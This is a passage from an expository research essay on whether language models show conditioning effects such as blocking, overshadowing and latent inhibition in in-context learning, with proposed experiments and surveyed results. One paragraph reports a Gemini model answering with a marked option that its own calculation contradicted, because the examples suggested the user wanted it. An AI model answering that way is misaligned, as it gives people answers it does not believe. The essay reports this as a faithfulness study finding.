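Day 11: dulmo. Result: none
Day 12: bonnick and arvel. Result: reaction
Day 13: bonnick. Result:
```

The control replaces "arvel" with "cresp" on days 1, 3, 4 and 6 and is otherwise identical. The response is the probability of "reaction" as the next word, divided by the combined probability of "reaction" and "none". If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by collecting many answers.

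Models split words into tokens differently, so the experimenter should check that all four names have the same number of tokens in the model under test, so that replacing arvel with cresp doesn't shift the position of every later line. The names should also rotate through the roles, because "bonnick" might sound more harmful than "dulmo". Four names can fill the four roles in 24 ways, which makes 48 prompts with the controls. Because these prompts reuse the same words, the experimenter should repeat the test with several dozen sets of names and treat each set, rather than each prompt, as one independent observation.

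Replacing bonnick with other foods on day 13, each in a fresh copy of the prompt, can show whether the model learned anything from the diary. In the blocking diary, the model should give arvel a high probability of a reaction and dulmo a low one. A food that appears nowhere in the diary shows the model's default guess. In the control diary, the probability for bonnick should be clearly above that default. If it isn't, blocking will be hard to detect, as in some of the failed rodent experiments.

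The opposite problem arises if both answers are close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 95% gives a blocking index of only 0.04, although the odds of a reaction drop from 99:1 to 19:1. Comparing odds as well as probabilities would make this drop visible. A second probe, "bonnick and dulmo", would also help. Dulmo has always preceded no reaction, so the answer depends on how strongly bonnick predicts a reaction, much as in Qiao's summation test.

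### What different results would mean

The basic comparison can show blocking but not what causes it, so two more diaries are worth adding. One marks the early arvel days as "none" instead of "reaction", so that arvel looks harmless before the joint days begin. The other tests for backward blocking by putting the joint days first and the arvel-only days second. This second diary needs its own control in the same order, with cresp in place of arvel on the later days.

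The table shows what five simple procedures would predict for bonnick. The first copies the most common results in the diary regardless of food. The second looks up similar lines and gives lines with bonnick ten times the weight of others. The other three use the earlier assumptions: the delta rule has a learning rate of 0.3, least squares has a penalty of 1, and causal inference gives each food a 30% prior chance of being harmful.

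| Procedure | Blocking diary | Control diary | Arvel harmless at first | Joint days first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying common labels | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Looking up similar lines | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Delta rule | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Exact least squares | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Causal inference | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The scales differ, so the pattern across a row matters more than the exact numbers. In this simplified version, the control with the joint days first would give the same values as the ordinary control.

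Equal responses in the blocking and control diaries suggest label copying or lookup. The probes for other foods can distinguish the two, because a model that only copies common labels would give the same answer for dulmo as for bonnick.

If blocking appears, the diary where arvel starts out harmless is especially useful. Under a delta rule, bonnick ends up with the same strength as in the control, because the early arvel days without a reaction leave arvel's strength at zero. A causal reasoner would conclude that bonnick must have caused the reactions on the joint days. This diary mentions each food as often as the blocking diary does but contains four fewer reactions, which would lower the answer of a model that copies labels. A higher response to bonnick than in the control would therefore be good evidence that the model uses what happened after arvel.

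Least squares and causal inference predict similar patterns, so an experimenter can't use these diaries to distinguish deliberate reasoning from a good statistical fit. To separate them, the experimenter can tell the model how the effects of harmful foods combine. Suppose the first line explains that one harmful food causes a mild reaction and two together cause a severe one, and that every reaction in the diary is mild. Arvel must then be the only harmful food in the blocking diary, so the probability that bonnick is harmful falls to 0. In the control, exactly one of arvel and bonnick must be harmful, so that probability is 0.50. Least squares applied to the presence or absence of reactions would give the same answers as before.

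### With and without written reasoning

Many models can write out their reasoning before answering, and some do so by default, so the test should include answers both with and without written reasoning. The two can differ. In Dettki's study, step-by-step reasoning helped some models that had not explained away without it, such as Claude 3 Haiku, but slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini.

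Written reasoning could produce blocking even if the model's attention layers do not. Once a model has written "arvel explains the reactions", that sentence becomes part of the context, and the final answer can rely on it. The model may also recognize the experiment and describe the result it would expect from psychology textbooks, so the experimenter should read the reasoning as well as score the answers.

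Reasoning could also remove a difference seen in direct answers. A model might give 50% in both diaries if its reasoning takes into account that bonnick never appeared alone. In people, Schmidt and De Houwer found clearer signs of blocking in explicit judgments than in quick key presses.

Blocking that appears only when the model writes out its reasoning would therefore suggest causal inference rather than an attention layer with a delta rule. Blocking in direct answers would be more relevant to the delta-rule hypothesis, particularly if the answers matched the delta rule's row in all four diaries. But it wouldn't rule out causal inference, because a model with dozens of layers can carry out several steps before it produces a word.

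## Does a strong feature of the examples overshadow a weaker one?

Overshadowing needs no earlier training phase, so it could arise in any prompt with labeled examples. For instance, reviews labeled 1 may be more positive than those labeled 0, but they may also be shorter or contain more exclamation marks. Experiments clearly show that models rely on some features of examples more than others, but not that the stronger feature reduces what a model learns about a weaker one, because no experiment also gave the model examples in which only the weaker feature predicted the label.

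### Examples that fit two rules

Researchers call examples underspecified when two rules explain all the labels equally well. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 a series of prompts, each containing 16 such examples. In one experiment, every review labeled 1 was positive and ended in an exclamation mark, while every review labeled 0 was negative and ended in a period. The models then labeled 1,200 reviews in which the two features disagreed. For a positive review ending in a period, a model following sentiment would answer 1, and a model following punctuation would answer 0.

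The original GPT-3 followed sentiment 98.3% of the time, and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI also trained to follow instructions, did so 99.1% of the time. Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the other feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed that feature instead of sentiment.

| Feature paired with sentiment | Examples only | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanation after each example | Half the examples contradict sentiment |
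|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 3.4% | About 15% | 49.5% | 2.0% |
| Source (movie or restaurant site) | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.4% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% | 23.9% |

Labels such as "movie" and "other", or an instruction to identify the source, almost completely reversed the model's preference for sentiment over source. The same methods barely made the model rely more on punctuation.

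The most surprising result is the one for punctuation, in the last column. The model followed sentiment on 98% of the test reviews, even though punctuation predicted the labels of all 16 examples and sentiment predicted only eight, no better than chance. A learner with no initial preference would have followed punctuation, so most of the model's preference for sentiment must come from its training.

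Preferences also varied with the task and the model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, the original GPT-3 followed the genre of the text 88.5% of the time, while text-davinci-002 followed the implication 65.9% of the time. Neither model had a clear preference when the labels fit both the toxicity of a comment and the group it mentioned.

### Newer models and shortcuts

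Later models have similar preferences. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the models had to name a yellow cube. Across three kinds of task, the models generally relied more on shape than on color, though how much more varied.

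When the examples were text, the models shifted toward whichever feature the description mentioned first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may use the order as a hint, because people often mention the most useful detail first. An overshadowing test should therefore mention each feature first equally often.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests models on the same questions after examples that fit several rules and after examples that fit only one. Even large models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, were less accurate when the examples fit several rules, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

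Other experiments add a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the label in the examples but is unrelated to the intended task. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), Tang, Kong and colleagues put a word or a neutral sentence at the end of every example with one of the labels. They then added the same word or sentence to test texts whose correct label was the other one. On one set of movie reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence.

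Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results were mixed. On product reviews, the sentence lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points for OPT-13B and by 59 for the much smaller OPT-2.7B. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found no consistent effect of size in OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In their examples, one label had long texts and the other had short texts, so length could serve as the shortcut. Models generally began to use length at around eight examples, and more examples typically strengthened the effect.

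A model may also follow a shortcut deliberately. In an experiment in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the prompt contained easy questions with a black square beside each correct answer. The final question had a square beside an option that could be wrong. In one case, a Gemini model wrote that its calculation favored another option but that the examples suggested the user wanted the marked one. The model still worked out the problem, but the square changed its answer. Models can also learn shortcuts during reinforcement learning, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports, but that process changes their weights.

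### Teaching the weak feature alone

Most of these tests set two features against each other. To test for overshadowing, the experimenter has to use one prompt in which punctuation and sentiment both predict the label and another in which only punctuation does, then test punctuation alone after each.

For the second prompt, the examples could be neutral statements such as "The shop opens at nine", with an exclamation mark for label 1 and a period for label 0. The test sentences should also be neutral, so that sentiment can't outweigh punctuation. Sentiment should be taught and tested in the same way, with punctuation held constant, which gives two ways of teaching each feature. The percentages below are invented and show how often the model's answer would follow each feature when that feature is tested alone.

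| Feature tested | Taught alone | Taught together: preference only | Taught together: overshadowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Punctuation | 80% | 80% | 56% |

In the first reading, the model learns just as much about punctuation when sentiment is present, but sentiment is stronger. In the second, sentiment reduces what the model learns about punctuation. The response to punctuation falls from 30 points above chance (50%) to 6. The equivalent of the blocking index is 1 − 6/30 = 0.80 in the second reading and 0 in the first.

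Testing the model on examples where the features disagree would hardly distinguish these cases. Suppose the model multiplies the features' odds. Sentiment at 99.5% gives odds of 199 to 1, and punctuation at 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in favor of sentiment are 199/4, or about 50 to 1, so the model follows sentiment 98% of the time. With overshadowing, it would follow sentiment 99% of the time. Si and colleagues' results of 98.3% and 99.1% would fit either reading.

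A third possibility is that the model barely learns about punctuation even when nothing else predicts the label, so there would be almost no learning about it for sentiment to reduce. The 2.0% in the last column of Si and colleagues' results suggests that this might have been true of text-davinci-002.

The source of the review looks like a better choice of weaker feature. Text-davinci-002 followed the source only 7.6% of the time when sentiment was equally predictive, but 99.3% of the time when the labels on half the examples contradicted sentiment. The increase resembles release from overshadowing, but the contradicting examples also showed the model how to label exactly the kind of review used in the test. The model could have copied the labels of similar examples, without having learned any less about the source when sentiment was equally predictive.

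Similarity could also distort the new test, because neutral examples resemble the neutral test sentences more than emotional reviews do. Another prompt could teach the punctuation cue with reviews that are all positive, whatever their label. The examples would then be as emotional as the originals, but only punctuation would predict the label.

### Partial tests of overshadowing

Tang and colleagues' data allow one such comparison, but for the strong feature. They tested models on ordinary reviews after examples with and without the added shortcut. If the shortcut had overshadowed the meaning of the reviews, accuracy should have fallen. For OPT-13B on the movie reviews mentioned above, it fell from 96.0% to 94.5% with the word and to 92.5% with the sentence. With accuracy measured from chance, the overshadowing index is 0.03 for the word and 0.08 for the sentence. In the other OPT models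 and datasets, accuracy rose or fell by less than five points.

This is evidence that the shortcut didn't strongly overshadow meaning, but the test wasn't demanding. The shortcut appeared only in examples with one of the labels, and the models had already learned a lot about sentiment. The comparison also doesn't show whether meaning overshadowed the shortcut, which would be more likely than the reverse.

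*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models copy a nearby example or apply the rules in the prompt. The prompt introduced endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gave "zud-or-um" as the form for one big zud and asked for the form for many big wugs. Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example's ending gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the rule-based one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rules.

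If copying was suppressing a rule-based answer that the model could otherwise produce, preventing the copying should have allowed that answer to appear. The researchers trained SmolLM2-360M with a penalty that made ten attention heads nearly ignore the ending in the closest example. This shifted the balance between the two answers, but the model still never wrote the correct form when it had to produce one itself. The model apparently could not combine the endings, which is a simpler explanation than overshadowing. However, the model is very small, and other heads may still have carried information about the example.

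Even a clear case of overshadowing would not show that a model uses a delta rule. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found that transformers tend to choose the simplest explanation that fits the examples, and they saw the same tendency in GPT-4 on logic tasks. If sentiment already explains every label, the simplest rule leaves out punctuation. A model that chose this rule would respond weakly to punctuation after joint training but strongly after training with punctuation alone, even if it did not learn from prediction error.

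### Knowledge overshadowing

Knowledge overshadowing occurs when a model ignores part of a question because its training data contained a more common combination. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, and its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count mentions of each combination, and they found 431 for men and none for women. This imbalance is consistent with the error, although the count must have missed some women, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li.

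They then fine-tuned models on invented facts to control the imbalance between common and rare facts. Each common fact shared most of its wording with a rarer one that had a different answer. The hallucination rate is the share of rare questions that receive the common answer, divided by the share of common questions that the model answers correctly. For questions about where an event happened, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 51% to 74% when the ratio of common to rare facts increased from 10:1 to 100:1.

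Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens and fitted an equation to this relationship:

hallucination rate = α log(P/P₀)

P is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants. Multiplying P by the same factor always adds the same amount to the rate. Equations of the same form describe the effects of model size and relative length. Relative length is the total number of tokens in the shared and distinctive wording, divided by the number in the distinctive wording. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so the relative length is seven. Equations fitted to the random sequences predicted the rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%.

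The earlier fine-tuning results fit the equation less closely. As the ratio rose from 10 to 25, 50 and 100, Llama-2-7B's rate on location questions rose by 8, 8 and 7 points, roughly as the equation predicts. On questions about time, it rose by 5, 8 and 12 points, which is faster than logarithmic growth. The equation must also fail at high ratios because the rate cannot exceed 100%, a limit Llama-2-7B reached on the earlier paper's random sequences at a ratio of 100 to 1.

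Whether a larger model hallucinates more than a smaller one depends on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on similar random sequences. The hallucination rate often approached 100% early on and eventually returned to zero. Larger models began to make these errors sooner but recovered sooner.

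### Correcting the answer

The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues also proposes a remedy, called CoDA, that needs no further training. It hides words in the question one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without them. If hiding "African" barely changes the answer to a question about famous African machine-learning researchers, the model has probably ignored that word. CoDA then scores each possible next token by how much the hidden word raises its probability:

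score = log p(token with the full question) − log p(token with the word hidden)

Suppose the full question gives Bengio a probability of 40% and an African researcher 10%. With "African" hidden, the figures are 50% and 1%. Including the word multiplies Bengio's probability by 0.8 and the other researcher's by 10, so CoDA chooses the other researcher. CoDA considers only tokens at least 1% as likely as the most likely token, to avoid promoting nonsense.

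CoDA raised the accuracy of a Llama-2-7B chat model from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions whose context contradicted familiar facts. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% on the researchers' own synthetic questions. These are large improvements, but most of the answers were still wrong.

### How far the conditioning analogy holds

Knowledge overshadowing resembles the conditioning effect in that one part of the input has too little influence on the response. However, Kamin's light and noise predicted the same shock, while in the language-model experiments the shared words usually lead to one answer and the distinctive words require another. The problem is therefore closer to interference between facts than to competition between two cues that predict one outcome. The imbalance also comes from weight changes during training, so it provides no evidence about how a model learns from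 examples in a prompt.

The analogy works better for how the errors disappear. Suppose a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 is trained on rounds of ten common statements followed by one rare statement, with the common answer coded as 1 and the rare one as 0. Just before the rare statement, the response to the rare question is 0.45 in the first round, 0.12 in the tenth and 0.02 in the twentieth. The response falls because the distinctive word gradually gains a negative strength that cancels the effect of the shared words.

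A model trained with a Hebbian rule would never recover, because in each round the shared words gain ten units of strength for the common answer, while the shared and distinctive words together gain only two for the rare one. The recovery that Huang and colleagues observed therefore fits error-driven learning, as expected from gradient descent. They found that it began once the rare facts accounted for a large share of the remaining error.

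An experiment closer to conditioning would train one model on examples where the shared and distinctive words appear together with the same answer. It would train a second model on the distinctive words with that answer equally often, but without the shared words. If the distinctive words alone then produced the answer less reliably in the first model than in the second, the shared words would have overshadowed them in Pavlov's sense.

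## Does it matter whether a cue was seen early, late or without consequence?

Order affects how language models use context, but whether earlier or later items have more influence varies. In long lists of updates, models recover the first value of a fact far more reliably than the latest one. In short sets of labeled examples, an early study found that the last ones had the most influence. Latent inhibition, in which earlier exposure to a cue without consequence slows learning about it, appears to be untested in language models, and softmax attention could produce a similar effect just by averaging.

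### How averaging imitates latent inhibition

Suppose the food diary lists bonnick on eight days without a reaction and then on eight days with one. If a softmax layer gives equal weight to these 16 lines and none to lines about other foods, its response is 8/16. If the first eight days had listed cresp instead, only the reaction days would list bonnick, and the response to bonnick would be 1. In general, after k days with bonnick but no reaction and m days with both, the response is m/(k + m).

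The early days therefore dilute the evidence. In Pearce and Hall's theory, they instead reduce attention to bonnick. The table compares the two accounts after eight days without a reaction. The attention columns use the revised Pearce-Hall rule described earlier, with γ set to 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.3 times the current attention.

| Days with a reaction | Averaging: familiar cue | Averaging: fresh cue | Lost attention: familiar cue | Lost attention: fresh cue |
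|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

If the early days reduce attention, the familiar cue nearly catches up after eight reactions. Under averaging, it is still at half strength at that point and would need 72 reactions to reach 0.9. The order of the 16 days affects learning in the attention theory but doesn't change the average. The same ambiguity arises in studies of people. A participant who combines both phases has seen the cue precede the outcome only half the time, so a cautious response may accurately reflect the overall relation.

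Trained networks may not weight early and late lines equally. Extinction reverses the order of this design, with the cue paired with the outcome first and then shown alone. After eight trials of each kind, Qiao's one-layer softmax networks lost 94% of their response, whereas averaging predicts a loss of half. If later lines had the same extra weight when the outcome came second, the response would be 0.94 and there would be almost no latent inhibition.

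### Telling dilution from lost attention

*Learning About the CS During Latent Inhibition* describes it as well established that latent inhibition in animals is weaker when exposure and conditioning happen in distinctly different contexts. A diary could imitate this by placing the eight days without a reaction in one clinic and the eight days with a reaction in another. A weaker effect wouldn't rule out averaging, because a weighted average could also produce it. If lines from the clinic named in the test question get four times the weight of other lines, a test in the second clinic gives 32/(32 + 8) = 0.8, up from 0.5 with equal weights.

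Changing only the clinic named in the test question is more informative. Under averaging, a test in the first clinic gives 8/(8 + 32) = 0.2. The effect of lost attention should not depend on the clinic named, because it arises during learning on the reaction days, which are the same in either case. The experimenter should also test, in both clinics, a food that had no early exposure, because any association might weaken when the clinic changes. Qiao's softmax networks already showed a strong effect of the test context after extinction, so a similar result here would be unsurprising.

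Another test, which is one use of the summation test, is whether the familiar cue lowers the response to another cue when the two appear together. Psychologists use this to distinguish a cue that signals the absence of the outcome, which should lower the response, from one that is merely slow to gain strength. *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* reports that several studies found that a cue made familiar by exposure is slow to gain strength but does not suppress other cues.

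*Assessing the inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor in flavor-aversion learning* (Liberal, Rodríguez and Hall, 2021) reports at least one exception. Rats that had 16 exposures to a flavor without consequence were later slower to learn an aversion to it, whether the exposures presented the flavor alone or with a different new flavor each time. In a second experiment, exposure alongside new flavors also made the familiar flavor suppress the rats' response to another, separately conditioned flavor.

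In the diary version, suppose that arvel precedes a reaction on eight days, bonnick precedes none on eight other days, and the test asks about both foods together. If every line with either food has equal weight, averaging gives a reaction probability of 0.5, compared with 1 for arvel and a food that is new to the diary. Averaging therefore predicts suppression after simple exposure, unlike the usual result in animals. Lost attention predicts no suppression, because a cue that the model ignores adds nothing. Causal inference also predicts none, because a harmless food doesn't make a harmful one safe. A lack of suppression would therefore count against averaging, but it wouldn't prove that attention had fallen.

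In a written diary, unlike a silent conditioning chamber, the word "none" is itself an outcome that the model can learn to predict. To come closer to exposure without consequence, an experimenter could mention bonnick eight times in a shopping list before the diary begins, and mention another food instead in the control prompt. The list contains no "none" to average in, so dilution should not change how the model divides its probability between "reaction" and "none", but lost attention would still slow learning about bonnick.

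A brief search of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no direct test of latent inhibition in a language model. The conditioning tasks of Qin and colleagues are fairly close, but each signal has a bad consequence from the start. They would test latent inhibition if the signal first appeared several times without harm, and a control version had the same number of unrelated turns instead.

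The choice of control cue matters too. *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models* argues that new or rare signals in a prompt have an outsized influence on a model's attention and responses. If so, a control cue that first appears in the second phase might do well because it stands out among familiar words. The familiar cue would then look impaired by comparison, even if earlier exposure had not affected it.

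### Recent labels and persistent answers

The best-known recency effect in language models appears in few-shot prompts, which contain a few labeled examples before the question. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it mostly labeled new reviews as negative. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result may not hold for current models.

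Models can also persist with an old answer. In the A-not-B task, an infant watches an experimenter repeatedly hide a toy in place A and then hide it in place B. Young infants often still reach for A. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar error in language models, which reused previously successful answers even though the task had changed slightly.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the recency effect, because the old answer in an A-not-B task is also the more frequent one. If five examples support A and one supports B, weighting all six equally favors A by five to one, wherever the B example appears. Showing that early examples have more influence would require a task in which both answers occur equally often.

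### The first value and the last

In more recent experiments, researchers ask models directly for the first or last value of something that changes many times. Asking for the first value measures retroactive interference, in which later material disrupts memory for earlier material, and asking for the last value measures the reverse, proactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj asked both questions about the same lists, so differences in the material can't explain their results.

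The values were real members of their categories, such as impressionism and baroque for visual art, and consecutive updates always concerned different categories. With 300 values for each of 46 categories, a list had 13,800 assignments. Average accuracy for the first value fell from 96% with 50 values per category to 73% with 100 and 45.5% with 200, before reaching the 25% described earlier. All 39 models had a higher overall score for first values than for last values. Chattaraj and Raj contrast this with the typical human result, in which new material disrupts memory of old material more than old material disrupts memory of new, though the human pattern also depends on the procedure.

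The gap between first-value and last-value scores varied widely between models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for last values, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3. The averages are more reliable than the rankings because some figures for single models are doubtful. GPT-5 had the same first-value score as o1, but its accuracy at the longest length was only 38%. If accuracy is interpolated linearly between the tested lengths, that result would limit GPT-5's score to about 182 even if every other answer were correct.

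Larger models did better on first values. The number of parameters accounted for 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates. The six reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, also had an advantage only on first values.

The researchers also classified 5,409 errors on first values and 9,753 on last values, using 15 additional models with incomplete results.

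| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the last value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the models gave a wrong value, it almost always came from the right category, so they had found the cue but not the right occurrence of it. This fits the known behavior of induction heads, which are attention heads that match the current word to its earlier occurrences and favor whatever came next. This tendency, called forward contiguity, leads a model from "visual art" to one of its values. But the first and last occurrences of "visual art" match equally well, so the model needs separate information about order to choose between them.

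Chattaraj and Raj also report where in the list the wrong answers came from. With three values per category, wrong answers to the first-value question came from late positions on average (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1), while wrong answers to the last-value question came from early ones (0.12). Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because a wrong answer to the first-value question must come from later in the list, and a wrong answer to the last-value question must come from earlier. As the lists grew, both averages moved toward the middle, which guessing would also produce.

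The layout may have made the first value easier to find. The lists apparently began with one assignment for every category, followed by the shuffled updates. If so, every first value was in the opening 46 lines, but the last values were scattered. With random shuffling, a category's last value would be about 46 lines from the end on average, and someone reading a long list backward would have to read about 200 lines to find the last value of every category.

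### One fact, updated many times

Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models* by giving each list only one cue, so the last value was always on the last line. They tested 13 models on 200 synthetic lists with 32 to 512 updates. Each list paired a random English word with a series of other words. (Boyu Qiao, the first author, is not the Mu Qiao who trained the small networks.)

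Accuracy for the earliest value stayed near 100%, while accuracy for the latest fell as the lists grew. The gap widened quickly between 32 and 128 updates and leveled off from 256 in many models. It often exceeded 60 percentage points in small and medium-sized Llama and Qwen models, but was much smaller in Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Changing the instructions helped only some models. One version included two worked examples, and another told the model to treat the updates as a chain in which each value replaces the previous one. The table shows accuracy on synthetic lists.

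| Model | Earliest value | Latest value | Latest, with two examples | Latest, with the chain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 72.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 18.7% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 57.3% | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 55.3% | 66.7% | 52.0% |
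| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 80.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

The researchers also used 164 real facts, such as the successive presidents of Italy, each updated about nine times on average. Llama-3.1-8B gave the earliest value correctly 96% of the time and the latest 76%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 99% and 88%. The gap remained when they had a model rewrite the lists as stories.

The prompt could favor the earliest value because the model had to give both values in one answer, earliest first, so it had just written a competing value when it came to the latest one. Asking for the values in separate prompts, or in the opposite order, would show how much this matters. Chattaraj and Raj asked for only one of the two at a time and still found a gap, so the answer format is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

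In a sample of 100 lists with 32 updates, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct latest value for 36 lists and Llama-3.1-8B for 8. Llama's wrong answers came from throughout the list but tended to be early values. Qwen's wrong answers were mostly values near the end of the list, though some were not in the list.

The models' attention showed a similar difference. When the models answered wrongly, Qwen's attention was concentrated near the end of the list but spread over neighboring values, whereas Llama attended more to early values. When they answered correctly, both models' attention peaked at the latest value. These measurements are correlational, so they don't establish that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

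Qwen's errors show why low accuracy on the last value doesn't imply a preference for the first. If a model's answers were spread over a list of 32 values, with each value 10% less likely to be chosen than the one after it, the model would give the exact last value only 10% of the time, but 67% of its answers would come from the last ten lines. It would have a clear recency effect and still score badly on a test of the latest value. The earliest value may also be easier to identify because nothing comes before it, while the latest has to be distinguished from similar recent updates.

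### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Material | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A few labeled examples | Label a new text | Last labels had extra influence |
| *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* | Reasoning tasks with a repeated pattern of success | Solve a slightly changed task | Old answers persisted |
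| Chattaraj and Raj | 3–300 values for each of 46 categories | Give the first or the last value | First value easier |
| Qiao and colleagues | 32–512 values for one synthetic cue | Give the earliest and the latest value | Earliest value easier |

The most important difference between these studies may be what the model was asked. Zhao and colleagues did not ask about order, so they measured which examples influenced the model by default. The prompts in the two studies of updates specified which value to return, so those studies measured whether the model could follow that instruction. A model could have a strong default preference for recent labels and still fail to identify the last of 300 values.

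Length also matters. In Chattaraj and Raj's lists, models did about equally well on both questions when each category had only three values, so a short test would have shown little difference. The last example in a few-shot prompt is also right next to the question, while the last value for a category in a shuffled list may be many lines away from it.

The models' positional biases add to this. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that causal masking favors early material because more tokens can attend to it. They did not examine attention, and the Qwen errors show that a model can fail on the latest value while attending mainly to the end. Any claim that language models "remember first" or "favor the latest" therefore needs to specify the model, the list length and the question.

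### Separating position from learning

An order effect can be associative, meaning that it depends on what the model has already learned about a cue, or merely positional, meaning that the model gives more weight to certain positions in any prompt. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to at least present the same lines in both orders, keeping the total length and the distance between the final line and the test the same. The test question should not mention "first" or "latest", because then the result would partly measure how well the model follows an instruction about order.

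Testing other cues is just as important, because if the diary ends with several days marked "none", the model may answer "none" for any food. Asking about a food the diary never mentions would reveal this bias, and an associative effect should be larger for arvel than for that food. Adding unrelated lines between arvel's last appearance and the test would show whether the effect depends on distance.

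The experimenter can also measure the effect of position by putting a single arvel line at different points among unrelated lines and recording how strongly the answer follows it. If lines in the second half of the diary have 1.5 times the weight of lines in the first half, averaging over four arvel days of each kind would give 0.40 when the reactions came first and 0.60 when they came last, so a difference of that size needs no associative explanation.

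A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and no forgetting gives 0.18 and 0.76 for the same two diaries. But under that rule, a single arvel line has the same effect wherever it appears, as long as the other foods have distinct keys. So a large order effect with a flat position curve would be good evidence that later trials overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

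## Can training change which cues in the context a model follows?

A model can learn within a prompt that arvel precedes a reaction, but that knowledge disappears with the prompt. Training changes the weights, and so determines how the model responds to certain cues in every later prompt. It can therefore settle which cue the model will follow before the model reads any examples. Suppose the food diary listed peanuts instead of arvel. A model knows from training that peanuts can cause allergic reactions, so peanuts might start with a strength of 0.8 instead of 0. Under a delta rule, bonnick could then gain at most 0.1 from days when it was eaten with peanuts, compared with 0.5 if it was eaten with an unknown food, even if the diary never listed peanuts alone.

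Training can give almost any word this effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late part of the training data for Olmo-3-7B, an open model. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When they made its replies begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of math problems, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data.

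"Okay" still worked as well (38.3%), although the edited data no longer contained it. Its effect disappeared only when the researchers also used it to introduce short questions, which cut accuracy to 0.2%. This matches the Rescorla-Wagner model, in which a cue's strength stays the same while the cue is absent but falls when the cue starts to precede something else. The experiment tested one cue at a time, so it shows conditioning but not competition between cues.

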